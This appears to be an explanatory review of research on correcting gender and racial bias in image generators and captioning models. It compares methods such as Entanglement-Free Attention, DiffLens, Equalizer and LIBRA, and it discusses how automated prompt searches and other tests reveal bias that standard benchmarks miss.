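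Similarity scores mean little without the deviation ratio, because a method that did nothing would preserve every scene perfectly. Concept Algebra, which edits the model's noise predictions, has fairly high similarity scores partly because it corrected little of the bias. When the researchers strengthened it by steering towards "female person" or "male person", its gender deviation fell to 0.02, but its DINO similarity dropped from about 0.83 to 0.734.

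This explanation doesn't apply to EFA's high scores. EFA picks a gender at random for each image, so about half the people have to change gender, whatever the original mix was. With four racial groups, about three quarters have to change race.

Naming a place in the prompt, as in "photo of doctor in hospital", made the older methods worse at both balancing gender and preserving the background. On these prompts, UCE had a gender deviation of 0.49 and a background PSNR of 16.78, compared with 0.06 and 29.70 for EFA.

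Some corrections also changed pictures with no people in them. Park and colleagues had each corrected model generate images from 14,926 captions of scenes without people. They compared these images with the original model's images using FID, a distance between two collections of images that is 0 when they match. After the gender correction, the distance was 15.78 for Interpret Diffusion, 11.65 for UCE, 1.92 for fine-tuning and 0.23 for EFA.

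### What the similarity scores leave out

A low similarity score shows that the scene changed, but the change may be harmless. Suppose half of the doctors a model generates are in offices and half are in hospital wards. A correction that swapped every doctor's setting would score badly, even though the overall mix of settings would be the same. A harmful change can also score well. For example, a correction that only gave the women pink coats would keep the score high while creating a new stereotype.

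Even a small edit can change an image's whole composition, so it would help to know how similar two uncorrected images of the same occupation are when they are generated from different noise. Park and colleagues don't report this. If that similarity were close to 0.616, Interpret Diffusion would in effect be generating a new scene each time, which is a loss of control but not in itself a social bias.

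Broken images could also lower the scores. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, found that UCE, fine-tuning and Interpret Diffusion all sharply increased the share of images that a classifier couldn't recognise as the requested occupation. They argue that the text encoder and the image network adapt to each other during training, so correcting only one gives the other signals it can't process.

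The masks come from the original image, so if a man with short hair becomes a woman with long hair, some of the hair falls outside the mask and counts as a change in the background. PSNR and LPIPS don't measure changes to clothing or facial expression, because these fall inside the mask. DINO's score includes these changes but doesn't separate them from the intended change to the face.

Two choices in the test may have made EFA look better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers kept only seeds for which the original model drew a detectable face, and they acknowledge that EFA struggles when faces are unclear. They also used CLIP to label gender and race, although Luo and colleagues found CLIP much less reliable on race than on gender.

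The claim about housing is based on example images. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many houses became poorer, or for which groups. To test the claim, someone could rate the condition of several hundred houses without seeing the men, then compare the ratings by the men's race before and after the correction.

Evidence suggests that the model already linked race and housing before mitigation. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, asked an uncorrected Stable Diffusion for "a photo of an African man and his fancy house" and got a simple hut or a broken structure. Replacing "fancy house" with "mansion" didn't help. When they asked for a "wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house was no better.

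These are also selected examples, and "African" refers to a place as well as a group of people, so the word could change the house for reasons other than race. Still, the examples suggest that the corrections exposed an existing bias. It seldom showed before because a prompt for a successful man seldom produced a Black man.

### How Entanglement-Free Attention confines the change

EFA adds two things to the cross-attention layers: the words for the chosen group, such as "a female person", and a small network that decides how much attention each region should pay to them. The new calculation is

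output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, s]) × [V, Vₐ]

QKᵀ/√d holds the original scores for how well each word matches each region, and V is what those words contribute. The small network predicts the extra scores s, and Vₐ is what the added words contribute. Softmax turns all the scores for a region into weights that add up to 1. If s is high, as it should be on the face, the added words take some weight from the original words, but if s is very low, they get almost none and the region stays as it was.

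Park and colleagues trained the small network to tell these regions apart:

1. They had Stable Diffusion generate 2,000 images for each group, from prompts such as "a female person", and masked the person in each image.
2. They added noise to an image of a woman and gave the model a matching prompt. Since this image needs no correction, the training pushes the extra attention towards zero everywhere.
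3. They gave the model a noisy image of a woman with a prompt for a man, which imitates a model whose bias pulls towards men. The training rewards the network for restoring the woman inside the mask and penalises extra attention outside it.
4. To generate a new image, EFA picks a group at random with equal odds and applies the attention it has learned for that group. It no longer needs a mask, because the network has learned where people usually appear in the model's internal features.

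Training changes only the small network and leaves Stable Diffusion's own weights fixed. EFA also acts only in layers that represent the image as a coarse 16 × 16 grid. Extending it to finer layers left the gender balance the same but lowered the background PSNR from 32.52 to 30.65.

Even without the masks, EFA scored better than every older method on gender, with a background PSNR of 29.31 and a DINO similarity of 0.888. The researchers think this is because attention locates the person reasonably well on its own, since the regions that respond to the word "male" are mostly the ones that have to change to show a woman.

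EFA protects the surroundings better than the portrayal of the person. Its training images come from Stable Diffusion, so whatever clothes, age or expression the model associates with "a female person" are inside the mask, and EFA is trained to reproduce them. Park and colleagues report that clothes and accessories hardly change, and the doctors in their example images keep their coats and stethoscopes. But the researchers didn't count how often this happens or compare men with women.

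In scenes with several people, a single correction may also give everyone the same race or gender. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) measured this on 4,500 FLUX images per method, each showing two to four people. They scored each image from 0, when everyone has the same race and gender, to 1, when the group is as mixed as its size allows. Their earlier method, which steers the text embedding, cut the racial deviation across all images from 0.748 to 0.079, but the average diversity within an image fell from 0.524 to 0.285. The races were almost evenly represented overall because one image showed only Black nurses, for example, and the next only Asian ones.

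Sambandham and Schön's new method finds each person partway through generation and steers them separately, inside their own mask. Diversity within images rose to 0.794, with a racial deviation of 0.299. Steering from an earlier step changed people's apparent race and gender more reliably but damaged the background, while steering from a later step kept the background but left too little time to change the people. They write that the steering doesn't affect clothing, but they base this on example images, and the masks include clothing here too.

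### Clothing, expression and status

Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) paid attention to backgrounds, poses, facial expressions and clothing, and several recognised stereotypes about culture or social class in the settings.

If gender balancing doesn't change how women and men are portrayed, its effect on expressions can be estimated from how often each group smiles. In *The Digital Mirror*, 74.5% of the women in Ideogram's images of workplaces smiled, compared with 33.3% of the men. If a set of images went from 10% women to 50% women, the share of people smiling would rise from about 37% to 54%, only because there were more women. A method that edited some of the men into women but kept their expressions would avoid this increase and produce more serious-looking women.

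The wording of a correction can also affect clothing and expressions. When Kupssinskü and colleagues corrected the gender of nurses, they steered the model away from a description that included "soft smile", "dress", "apron", "jewelry" and "caring woman". The new male nurses could therefore look less friendly as well as less feminine. The researchers say clothing, background and pose stayed the same, but they illustrate this with selected images and didn't count how often it happened.

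*When Cars Have Stereotypes* has the most direct before-and-after figures on how a correction changes styling by group, although it studies objects rather than people. It used prompts such as "car for women" to generate images, then used a vision-language model to record features like colour and body type. In 852 cases, all 20 images from a prompt shared a feature. For example, all 20 laptops that Flux.2 Pro made for women were rose gold.

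Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas reduced the differences between groups by 30.9% on average across three generators. The designs for each group became slightly more varied with Flux.2 Pro, but they became 9.9% more concentrated on a few features with GPT Image-1 and 19.3% more concentrated with Qwen-Image. In GPT Image-1, cars for men and cars for women became more alike because both converged on one default design. The overall change in variety was not statistically significant, so a larger test is needed to confirm the difference between the generators.

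The available evidence on how people are dressed comes from prompts that name a nationality. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) reports that American and British people were shown in suitable clothes for cooking, golf or hiking, while people of some other nationalities wore much the same outfit whatever they were doing. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) reports that traditional or impractical clothing was significantly related to a country's region and income group.

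Members of the depicted communities have objected to such images. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked eight groups of evaluators to judge images of their own cultures. Participants from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Qazaqstan and Uganda said the clothes came from their cultures but were too heavily patterned and out of date. Images meant to show Kampala, Uganda's capital, showed only rural areas and poorer people.

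None of these three studies corrected a model. They suggest that if a service diversified its images by adding nationalities to prompts, it could reach its target mix of people and still show many of them in costumes.

### When the original scene is the problem

Preserving the original scene helps when a method picks each person's group at random. If the scene doesn't depend on the group picked, every group gets the same range of scenes, so Black, Indian and White men would all stand in front of equally good houses.

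However, they would still share the scenes that the uncorrected model generates. In the Kampala example, correcting the gender balance while preserving everything else would give equal numbers of women and men, all in rural poverty. This result would score as a complete success in an evaluation based on similarity to the original.

Occupations have similar defaults. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 images of 92 occupations with four models, using prompts with no setting, a related setting or an unrelated one. Characteristic clothes and tools stayed common even in unrelated settings, as did demographic cues. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image showed every dancer as a woman in all three conditions. A correction that changed some of these dancers to men but preserved the rest of each image could leave the men in the outfits the model gives women.

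Preservation can also favour one culture. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for household objects without naming a place, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens were closer to its North American versions than to its Asian or African ones. Putting the same North American house behind every successful man would remove the difference in apparent wealth but also make that style of house the standard sign of success. A large modern house in Lagos or Delhi would be a good alternative, but PSNR, LPIPS and DINO would penalise it just as they would a hut.

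One way to avoid this problem is to check only the part of the image that should stay the same. In their earlier work on steering text embeddings, Sambandham and Schön asked several vision-language models whether the person in the image was, for example, a carpenter, and averaged the models' probabilities of answering "yes". This allows the background to change as long as the occupation is still recognisable. But a model may recognise a carpenter by a stereotypical outfit, and the question doesn't cover wealth or status.

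For the successful men, a correction should target the distribution of housing quality within each racial group. It could vary the architecture freely, as long as the share of houses in good condition was about the same for every group.

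## Can a debiased image generator still hide bias?

A debiased image generator can pass a standard test of gender balance and still draw mostly men for other ordinary prompts. This remaining bias resembles the covert dialect bias in language models.

Standard tests can miss bias in a debiased image generator because their prompts are too uniform, often little more than "a photo of the face of a doctor". An average over many occupations can also hide a large skew in one of them.

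In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) tested FairDiffusion, which adds demographic words to prompts, on 20 occupations. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 59 to 14 percentage points. But the gap for nurses was still 62 points, with women making up 81% of the generated nurses.

### The origin of the argument

The argument that debiasing hides bias instead of removing it comes from research on word embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words in language software. Researchers had defined a word's gender bias as the dot product of its vector with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One debiasing method took the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and subtracted their component along that difference. Another trained new vectors that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could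 then drop.

Both methods greatly reduced bias by that definition. However, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) pointed out that most of the distances between the neutral words stayed the same. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

To measure this, they took the 500 words with the strongest male associations and the 500 with the strongest female ones, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with almost 100% before debiasing and 50% by chance. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original association correctly 88.9% of the time for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

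The results show that the information can be recovered, at least for the most gendered words, but they don't show that any particular application uses it. For an image generator, the more direct question is whether a realistic prompt can bring the bias back.

### Searching for prompts that expose bias

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built a tool that looks for such prompts, called Bias-Guided Prompt Search. A search for prompts that produce men works like this:

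1. The language model Mistral 7B is told to write a prompt for a photo of a person without mentioning gender. The text always begins "A photo of a person working as a".
2. Mistral proposes ways to continue each unfinished prompt by one token (a word or part of a word), for 100 candidates in total.
3. The image generator applies each candidate to 10 half-finished images that started from different noise. A simple classifier reads the activations in the middle of the network and estimates the probability that each image will show a man.
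4. The search scores each candidate on how natural it is and how strongly it leans towards men, then keeps the 10 best. This technique is called beam search.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the prompts are finished or reach 20 tokens, and the search returns the one with the best score.

The score is

log P(prompt) + λ × log(average probability of a man)

where P(prompt) is how likely Mistral would be to write the prompt, and λ sets how much the skew counts. With λ at 10, raising the average probability of a man from 0.6 to 0.8 makes up for text that is about 18 times less likely. With λ at 100, it makes up for text that is about three trillion times less likely, so the search can settle on some strange sentences.

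For each test, Plitsis and colleagues produced 100 prompts and used a language model to help remove any that revealed the person's gender. They then generated 10 images per prompt and classified the faces.

### Results for gender

The study compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two debiased versions. One had a text encoder fine-tuned with the method of Shen and colleagues, who had reported that the method also worked in styles and contexts missing from its training prompts, such as an oil painting of a philosopher reading.

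The other version used DiffLens, a method designed to correct bias during generation. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. DiffLens translates the activations of one layer into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This makes each feature more likely to represent a single recognisable thing, such as a hairstyle. DiffLens then finds the features that contribute most to a classifier's gender prediction, and strengthens or weakens only those.

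The table shows the average share of men. The curated prompts are the ones Shen and colleagues used for testing, and the searched prompts use λ = 100.

| Prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by Mistral | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Written by Mistral, asked to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Found by searching for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

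The original model's 53% is misleading because it averages occupations that skew in opposite directions. Plitsis and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's 49% to real debiasing on prompts like these.

Most of the fine-tuned model's increase from 49% to 76% men came without a search. Mistral's ordinary prompts gave 59% men, and asking it to subtly favour men gave 73%. The search added three points, which is within the margin of error. It made more difference for DiffLens, raising the share of men from 46% with the subtle request to 67%.

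DiffLens overcorrected on the curated prompts, producing 31% men. It produced 44% men on Mistral's ordinary prompts, so in this case the standard test made the model look more skewed than it was on more varied prompts. DiffLens applies its adjustment at a fixed strength, which may be why it overshot on some prompts and not on others.

Searching for prompts that produce images of women had less effect on the debiased models. The share of women reached 66% in the original model but only 42% in the fine-tuned one. In DiffLens it reached 71%, slightly more than the 69% on curated prompts.

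### How wording changes the result

The searched prompts mention different occupations from the curated ones, so some of the increase in men could come from prompts about mechanics and programmers. To isolate the effect of wording, Plitsis and colleagues fixed the occupation and searched only over the rest of the sentence. In the original model, the share of women among engineers rose from 21% to 68%, and among nurses from 52% to 87%. They didn't repeat this test with the debiased models.

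A short phrase in a prompt can change the gender balance of the generated images. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. For artists, "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. The last phrase is a weaker example of hidden bias, because many people would expect it to describe a woman.

Other examples are too noisy to interpret. A medical professional in a lab coat was a man in 67% of images when holding a stethoscope and in 30% when holding a clipboard. With about 10 images of each, a difference that large could easily be chance. One prompt, about a violinist in a sunlit studio, appears in the paper's lists of both female-biasing and balanced prompts. The averages in the table are more reliable because each covers hundreds of images.

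People would also be unlikely to type some of the prompts the search produced, such as "a scientist rugbyging over a complex laboratory equation". GPT-5 gave the curated prompts an average plausibility score of 3.80, compared with 2.60 for searched prompts at λ = 100. With λ at 10, the fine-tuned model generated only 64% men from the searched prompts.

The filter may also have missed some prompts that reveal gender. It removed 22% of the prompts found in the search for men in the fine-tuned model, but one of the paper's published examples describes a doctor committed to "her" patient's well-being. Any that remained would make the hidden bias look larger than it is.

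### Results for race

The race classifier uses four groups: White (including Middle Eastern and Latino people), Black, Asian and Indian, so an even split would be 25% each. Each cell in this table shows the share of White people, then the share of Black people. The last row comes from two separate searches, one for each group.

| Prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
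| Curated | 77%, 10% | 28%, 23% | 46%, 40% |
| Written by Mistral | 76%, 6% | 48%, 13% | 59%, 24% |
| Found by searching for each group | 82%, 27% | 40%, 19% | 60%, 24% |

The fine-tuned model was nearly balanced on the curated prompts, but when Mistral wrote the prompts without any search, 48% of the people in the images were White. Searching for prompts that produce White people gave a lower share, 40%. Changing the prompts was therefore enough to bring back the racial skew, and the search did not increase it.

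The curated results for DiffLens also underrepresent Asian and Indian people. White and Black people together made up 86% of the images, almost the same as the 87% in the original model. That leaves about 14% for Asian and Indian people combined, when an even split would give them 50%. DiffLens raised the share of Black people by lowering the share of White people, and barely changed the combined share of the other two groups.

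### Concealment or amplification?

These results mostly show concealment, because the fine-tuned model still has a bias towards men that the curated prompts don't reveal. However, its worst case of 76% is milder than the original model's 91%. On Mistral's ordinary prompts, which were the same for both models, fine-tuning reduced the share of men from 19 points above an even split to 9. Shen and colleagues' claim that the method works in new contexts is therefore partly right. It helped on unfamiliar prompts, but less than the curated test suggested.

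DiffLens is a partial exception because it overcorrected for gender, making women a large majority on the curated prompts, where the original average was nearly even. The study didn't measure whether correcting gender also changed race, age or clothing, so it provides no evidence of spillover.

The search also can't estimate what a typical user sees, because it looks for the worst prompts. Mistral's ordinary prompts may be closer to real use, but Mistral picks some occupations more often than others. A better estimate would come from a random sample of real requests, or from a broad set of everyday scenes like the one Girrbach and colleagues used. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) varies the difficulty systematically, with 1,024 prompts at four levels of linguistic complexity.

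A worst-case search is more useful for finding faults to fix. Plitsis and colleagues trained one copy of the fine-tuned model for another 2,000 steps on prompts the search had found, and trained a second copy on standard occupation prompts for comparison. A new search for men reached 47% in the first copy and 71% in the second. This result is preliminary, and a different search method might find prompts that the extra training didn't cover.

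Another search method, MineTheGap by Cohen, Spingarn-Eliezer and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to refine a pool of prompts over many rounds and keep those that expose bias. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, starts from human-written prompts because automated methods tend to miss harms that depend on culture and context.

### Objects and accessories

Debiasing can also fail when the prompt mentions an ordinary item such as a hat. In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2026) tested debiasing methods on occupations with strong gender associations, first with plain prompts and then with additions such as "wearing a pink hat" or "carrying a briefcase". They generated 200 images for each occupation.

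The table shows their measure of gender imbalance, where 0 is an even split and higher scores mean more skew. The first figure in each cell is for plain prompts and the second is for prompts with accessories. The averages cover all the occupations tested.

| Method | Assistant | CEO | Mechanic | Nurse | Secretary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.26, 0.35 | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.69 | 0.97, 0.63 | 0.59, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.69 |
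| SelfDisc | 0.32, 0.37 | 0.17, 0.37 | 0.09, 0.42 | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.38, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.61 |
| DGDebias | 0.35, 0.55 | 0.04, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.78 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| FairQueue | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.04 |

Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods work poorly when prompts include accessories, but SelfDisc and DGDebias barely reduced the average imbalance on plain prompts either. The best example of hidden bias is DGDebias's images of CEOs, which were almost perfectly balanced on plain prompts, with a score of 0.04. The score rose to 0.61 when the prompts included accessories.

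When prompts included accessories, DGDebias was also more skewed than the uncorrected model for four of the five occupations listed. For mechanics, DGDebias scored 0.93 and the uncorrected model scored 0.69. The correction therefore increased skew on the axis it targeted for these prompts, rather than only hiding it. However, the score doesn't show the direction of the skew, so a high score for nurses could mean that nearly all were women, a stronger stereotype, or that nearly all were men, an overcorrection.

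FairQueue's images stayed balanced by gender but often failed to show the occupation, a problem that a test of gender balance alone would not detect. Li and colleagues scored how well each image matched its prompt from 0 to 1. On plain prompts, FairQueue averaged 0.33, compared with 0.74 for the uncorrected model.

Their own method removes the gender component from the words' embeddings and adds some of it back during generation whenever the image leans too far towards one gender. It scored 0.04 on imbalance with accessories, and its images matched the prompts about as well as the uncorrected model's.

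One of their examples shows why removing the component is difficult. For "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", removing the "woman" component from only the word "assistant", "pink" or "hat" didn't change the person's apparent gender. Removing it from the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" did change it. But when they removed it from both phrases at once, the image showed a hat and no person, because the direction for "woman" also carries the information that there is a human in the picture.

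Accessories were also associated with particular settings and clothes. Assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among grass and trees, and some people carrying briefcases wore suits with every debiasing method. Li and colleagues didn't count these cases.

### Links inside the model

Chakraborty and colleagues looked for hidden bias inside the generator, much as Gonen and Goldberg had in word embeddings. They used cross-attention to map which parts of an image respond to a demographic word, such as "gender", and which respond to the occupation. They marked the 30% of pixels with the strongest response to each and calculated the overlap:

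overlap = pixels marked for both / pixels marked for either

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the overlap between the pixels marked for gender and those marked for occupation averaged 0.363, compared with about 0.18 for two randomly placed sets of the same size. This means just over half of the pixels marked for one were also marked for the other.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that FairDiffusion raised this overlap to 0.393, although it made the numbers of men and women more equal. They conclude that balanced output can leave bias intact inside the model, and that some corrections may strengthen it. But the other three methods they tested lowered the overlap, and one of them, H-Space, reduced it to 0.312 while achieving the best gender balance.

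The apparent increase for race is probably a typing error. According to the paper's summary, FairDiffusion raised the overlap between race and occupation from 0.414 to 0.438. But the results for individual occupations average 0.441 without FairDiffusion and 0.438 with it, so the overlap hardly changed. The increase for gender matches the results for individual occupations and appears in 19 of the 20.

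Overlap is also a doubtful measure of bias. The prompts ask for "a photo of the face of" someone in an occupation, so both words should draw attention to the face even in an unbiased model. If overlap reflected stereotyping, it should be higher for occupations with a larger gender imbalance. Instead, in the uncorrected model's images, journalists were almost equally split between male and female but had an overlap of 0.434, while mechanics were 94% one gender but had an overlap of only 0.175. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between overlap and imbalance is about -0.3.

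Chakraborty and colleagues also designed a correction that reduces the overlap directly. It cut the overlap score for gender from 0.363 to 0.215, but the gap between men and women fell only from 59 to 48 points. Overlap would be better evidence of hidden bias if it predicted which occupations become skewed again when the prompts change, but they didn't test whether it does.

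## Do models that describe images show the same effect?

Correcting one form of gender bias in an image-captioning model can make another form worse. The clearest early example is Equalizer, a 2018 method that made captions more accurate about people's gender but, by a later measure, made the rest of the caption more stereotyped. There is much less evidence on whether such corrections affect bias related to race or age.

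### Equalizer

Captioning models, an early kind of vision-language model, were often trained on the COCO dataset, whose photographs show more than twice as many men as women. A model trained on its captions can learn to write "man" whenever it detects a snowboard, whoever is riding it.

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, designed Equalizer to make the model look at the person instead. It adds two penalties to the usual training, in which the model learns to reproduce human captions:

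- The first applies when the researchers have covered the person with a uniform patch. It equals |p(woman) − p(man)|, the difference between the probabilities of writing "woman" and "man", so the model learns to treat the two as equally likely when it can't see the person.
- The second applies when the person is visible, and divides the probability of the wrong gender by the probability of the right one. If the model looks at a woman and gives "woman" 50%, "man" 20% and "person" 30%, the penalty is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Because only the ratio matters, the model can still choose "person" when it is unsure.

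Misgendering, or naming the wrong gender, fell from 12.8% to 7.0%. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, it fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. The results on the first test set differed greatly by gender:

| Caption | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right gender | 46.3%, 57.4% | 75.1%, 59.0% |
| Names the wrong gender | 34.1%, 13.0% | 4.2%, 4.6% |
| Names no gender | 19.6%, 29.6% | 20.7%, 36.4% |

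Women gained the most. For men, the main change was that the model named their gender less often.

Burns and colleagues also checked how strongly the captions linked gender to objects. For male words, the average gap between generated and human captions fell from 0.193 to 0.147, and for female words it hardly changed. In images of kitchens, the ratio of women to men in the generated captions moved much closer to the ratio in human captions, but in images with umbrellas it moved further away, and the gap grew from 1.07 to 2.34.

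### Guessing gender from the rest of the caption

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, tested the whole caption instead of individual objects. If a model describes women and men in the same way, nobody should be able to guess a person's gender once the gendered words are gone. The test works like this:

1. Replace words such as "woman", "he" and "waitress" in the generated captions with a placeholder.
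2. Train a classifier to guess from the remaining words whether the image shows a woman or a man, using equal numbers of each.
3. Give each test caption a score equal to the classifier's confidence if the guess is right, or 0 if it is wrong, and average the scores.
4. Repeat this with human captions, after replacing any word that the model never uses, so that the two vocabularies match.
5. Subtract the human score from the model's score.

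The result is called LIC, for Leakage for Image Captioning:

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D, where each term is (1/N) Σ s(y) × 1[the guess for y is right]

N is the number of captions, s(y) is the classifier's confidence in its guess for caption y, and the bracket equals 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. LIC_M is the score for the model's captions, and LIC_D is the score for the human ones. Hirota and colleagues multiply the scores by 100. A classifier that found no clues to gender would be right half the time with 50% confidence, so captions without gender bias would score 25.

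The subtraction is needed because women and men do different things in the photographs. If most of the baseball players are men, "throwing a ball" is a clue to gender even in an accurate caption. A positive LIC therefore means the model's captions reveal more about gender than human captions do.

Hirota and colleagues applied several measures to the same captioning model, NIC+, with and without Equalizer:

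| Measure | Without Equalizer | With Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Score for the model's captions (LIC_M) | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| LIC | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Amplified links between gender words and other words | 6.07 | 5.08 |
| Amplified bias from objects to gender | 2.08 | 3.05 |
| Amplified bias from gender to objects | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Equalizer reduced misgendering but gave the model the highest LIC of the nine models in the study. LIC rose by 4.6 points, much more than it varied between ten training runs of the classifier. With two other text encoders, it rose by 5.5 and 3.2 points.

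Hirota and colleagues suggest that Equalizer makes the model more likely to use words associated with the gender it has recognised, even when the image doesn't support them. But the same increase could occur without any change in the model's associations. Suppose a model tends to add "in a suit" after "man" and "in a dress" after "woman". If it mistakes a woman for a man, it may describe her as "in a suit", which leads the classifier to predict the wrong gender. When Equalizer corrects the mistake, the description changes to "in a dress" and the classifier predicts correctly. LIC rises because the correction lets the classifier detect a stereotype the model already had.

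The other models in the study fit this explanation. Across the seven that were not versions of NIC+, the correlation between misgendering and LIC was about -0.76, so models that made fewer gender errors generally had higher LIC scores. These models were also better at captioning in other ways, which could also explain the pattern. A more direct test would give NIC+ the same opening words, such as "a woman in a", with and without Equalizer, and compare the rest of the captions.

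Neutral words may also have contributed. In the results from Burns and colleagues, Equalizer left out gender for 36% of men and 30% of women. The masking doesn't hide words like "person", so their presence is a weak hint that the image shows a man. Guessing from that clue alone would be right about 53% of the time.

These changes all concern gender bias, so they aren't bias spillover as defined here. Hirota and colleagues tested for spillover once, by training a classifier to guess from the captions whether a person had darker or lighter skin. LIC for skin tone was 7.6 without Equalizer and 7.2 with it, so the gender correction showed no sign of increasing racial bias. But the test used only 220 images and could have missed a small effect.

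Making a model look more carefully at the person can't remove bias that comes from its language side. To measure that part, Hirota and colleagues hid both the person and the object most associated with gender from OSCAR, another captioning model. Its score fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still 14 points above the unbiased score of 25. They conclude that the language model produces much of the bias. But the rest of the scene was still visible, so some of the remaining clues could have come from the background.

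### Two directions of gender bias

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a T-shirt at a stove, and a model writes, "A woman in an apron is cooking dinner." The stove led the model to write "woman", which is bias from context to gender. The word "woman" then led it to write "apron", which is bias from gender to context. Equalizer addresses only the first error, so a model could still correctly identify a woman in a T-shirt but describe her as wearing an apron.

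*Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) gives a similar example from Equalizer. Given a photograph of a woman with a baby elephant, the model identified her gender correctly but described her as wearing a bikini and standing next to a dog.

Their method, LIBRA, corrects captions after another model has written them. It learns from human captions that the researchers have deliberately made more biased:

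1. To imitate bias from context to gender, they find captions that contradict a stereotype and swap the gender. A woman wearing a tie becomes a man wearing a tie.
2. To imitate bias from gender to context, they hide 15% of the words and have a language model fill them in. They keep the new caption if it makes the person's gender easier to guess by a set margin.
3. They also combine the two, by changing other words first and then swapping the gender.
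4. They train LIBRA to recover the original caption from the image and the biased version.

LIBRA did better than Equalizer on both kinds of bias:

| Model | Wrong gender | LIC |
|---|---|---|
| NIC+ | 14.6% | 1.4 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.8% | 6.8 |
| NIC+ with LIBRA | 5.1% | 0.4 |

The LIC scores are lower than in the main 2022 results but close to that study's scores from a fine-tuned BERT encoder, which were 1.8 without Equalizer and 7.3 with it.

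LIBRA lowered LIC in all nine other captioning models the researchers tried. In five of them, the captions then revealed less about gender than human captions did. But misgendering rose in the two models that had made the fewest gender errors, from 3.0% to 4.6% in OSCAR and from 3.5% to 4.1% in GRIT.

The researchers traced many of OSCAR's new errors to images where the person's gender was hard to see. OSCAR seems to guess the gender from context in such cases, and it is usually right because more than 90% of the skateboarders in the training data are men. LIBRA relies less on context but still names a gender, so it makes more mistakes. Hirota and colleagues suggest teaching it to write "person" instead, as Equalizer often does.

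Some of LIBRA's benefit comes from rewriting captions in general. A version trained on random errors instead of biased ones lowered LIC for one model, UpDn, from 4.7 to 2.2, while LIBRA lowered it to 1.5. That version didn't reduce misgendering in UpDn's captions, but LIBRA did.

LIBRA was designed for two genders, and its bias tests cover only gender. Hirota and colleagues warn that the approach may not work for race, because captions rarely mention race directly.

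### Training on counterfactual images

One way to correct newer vision-language models is to train them on counterfactual images, which show different people in nearly the same scene.

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2024), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, generated 170,832 such images, each with a caption. Each set shows one occupation and varies two attributes at once, such as race and gender. They used the images to test six models that only match images to text, including CLIP. For a neutral request such as "a construction worker", they measured how overrepresented the most common group was among the top results:

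skew = log(group's share of the results / group's target share)

With 12 combinations of race and gender, each should account for one of the top 12 images. If White men account for three, their skew is log 3, or about 1.1.

In all six models, the amount of gender bias depended on the race of the people in the images. A correction that looks successful on average could therefore leave a large gender gap within one racial group. Howard and colleagues report that training on their images reduces skew. A developer could also use the images to test for spillover by correcting gender bias alone and then measuring racial bias within each gender.

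In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that training on occupations alone is too narrow. They generated about 60,000 images covering 18 other concepts, such as "belligerent", "good student" and "earning money", and varied the gender, race and age of the people shown. They then asked four vision-language models which concept fitted each person.

The training method gives each image a weight of e^(−skew), so that stereotyped examples count for less. A person has a gender, a race and an age, but the method uses only the attribute with the largest skew. Suppose a model links nursing too strongly with women (a skew of 0.8) and too weakly with Black people (−0.5). An image of a Black female nurse gets a weight of 0.45 because of her gender, although correcting for race alone would give it a weight of 1.65. Correcting the larger bias could therefore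 slow progress on the smaller one.

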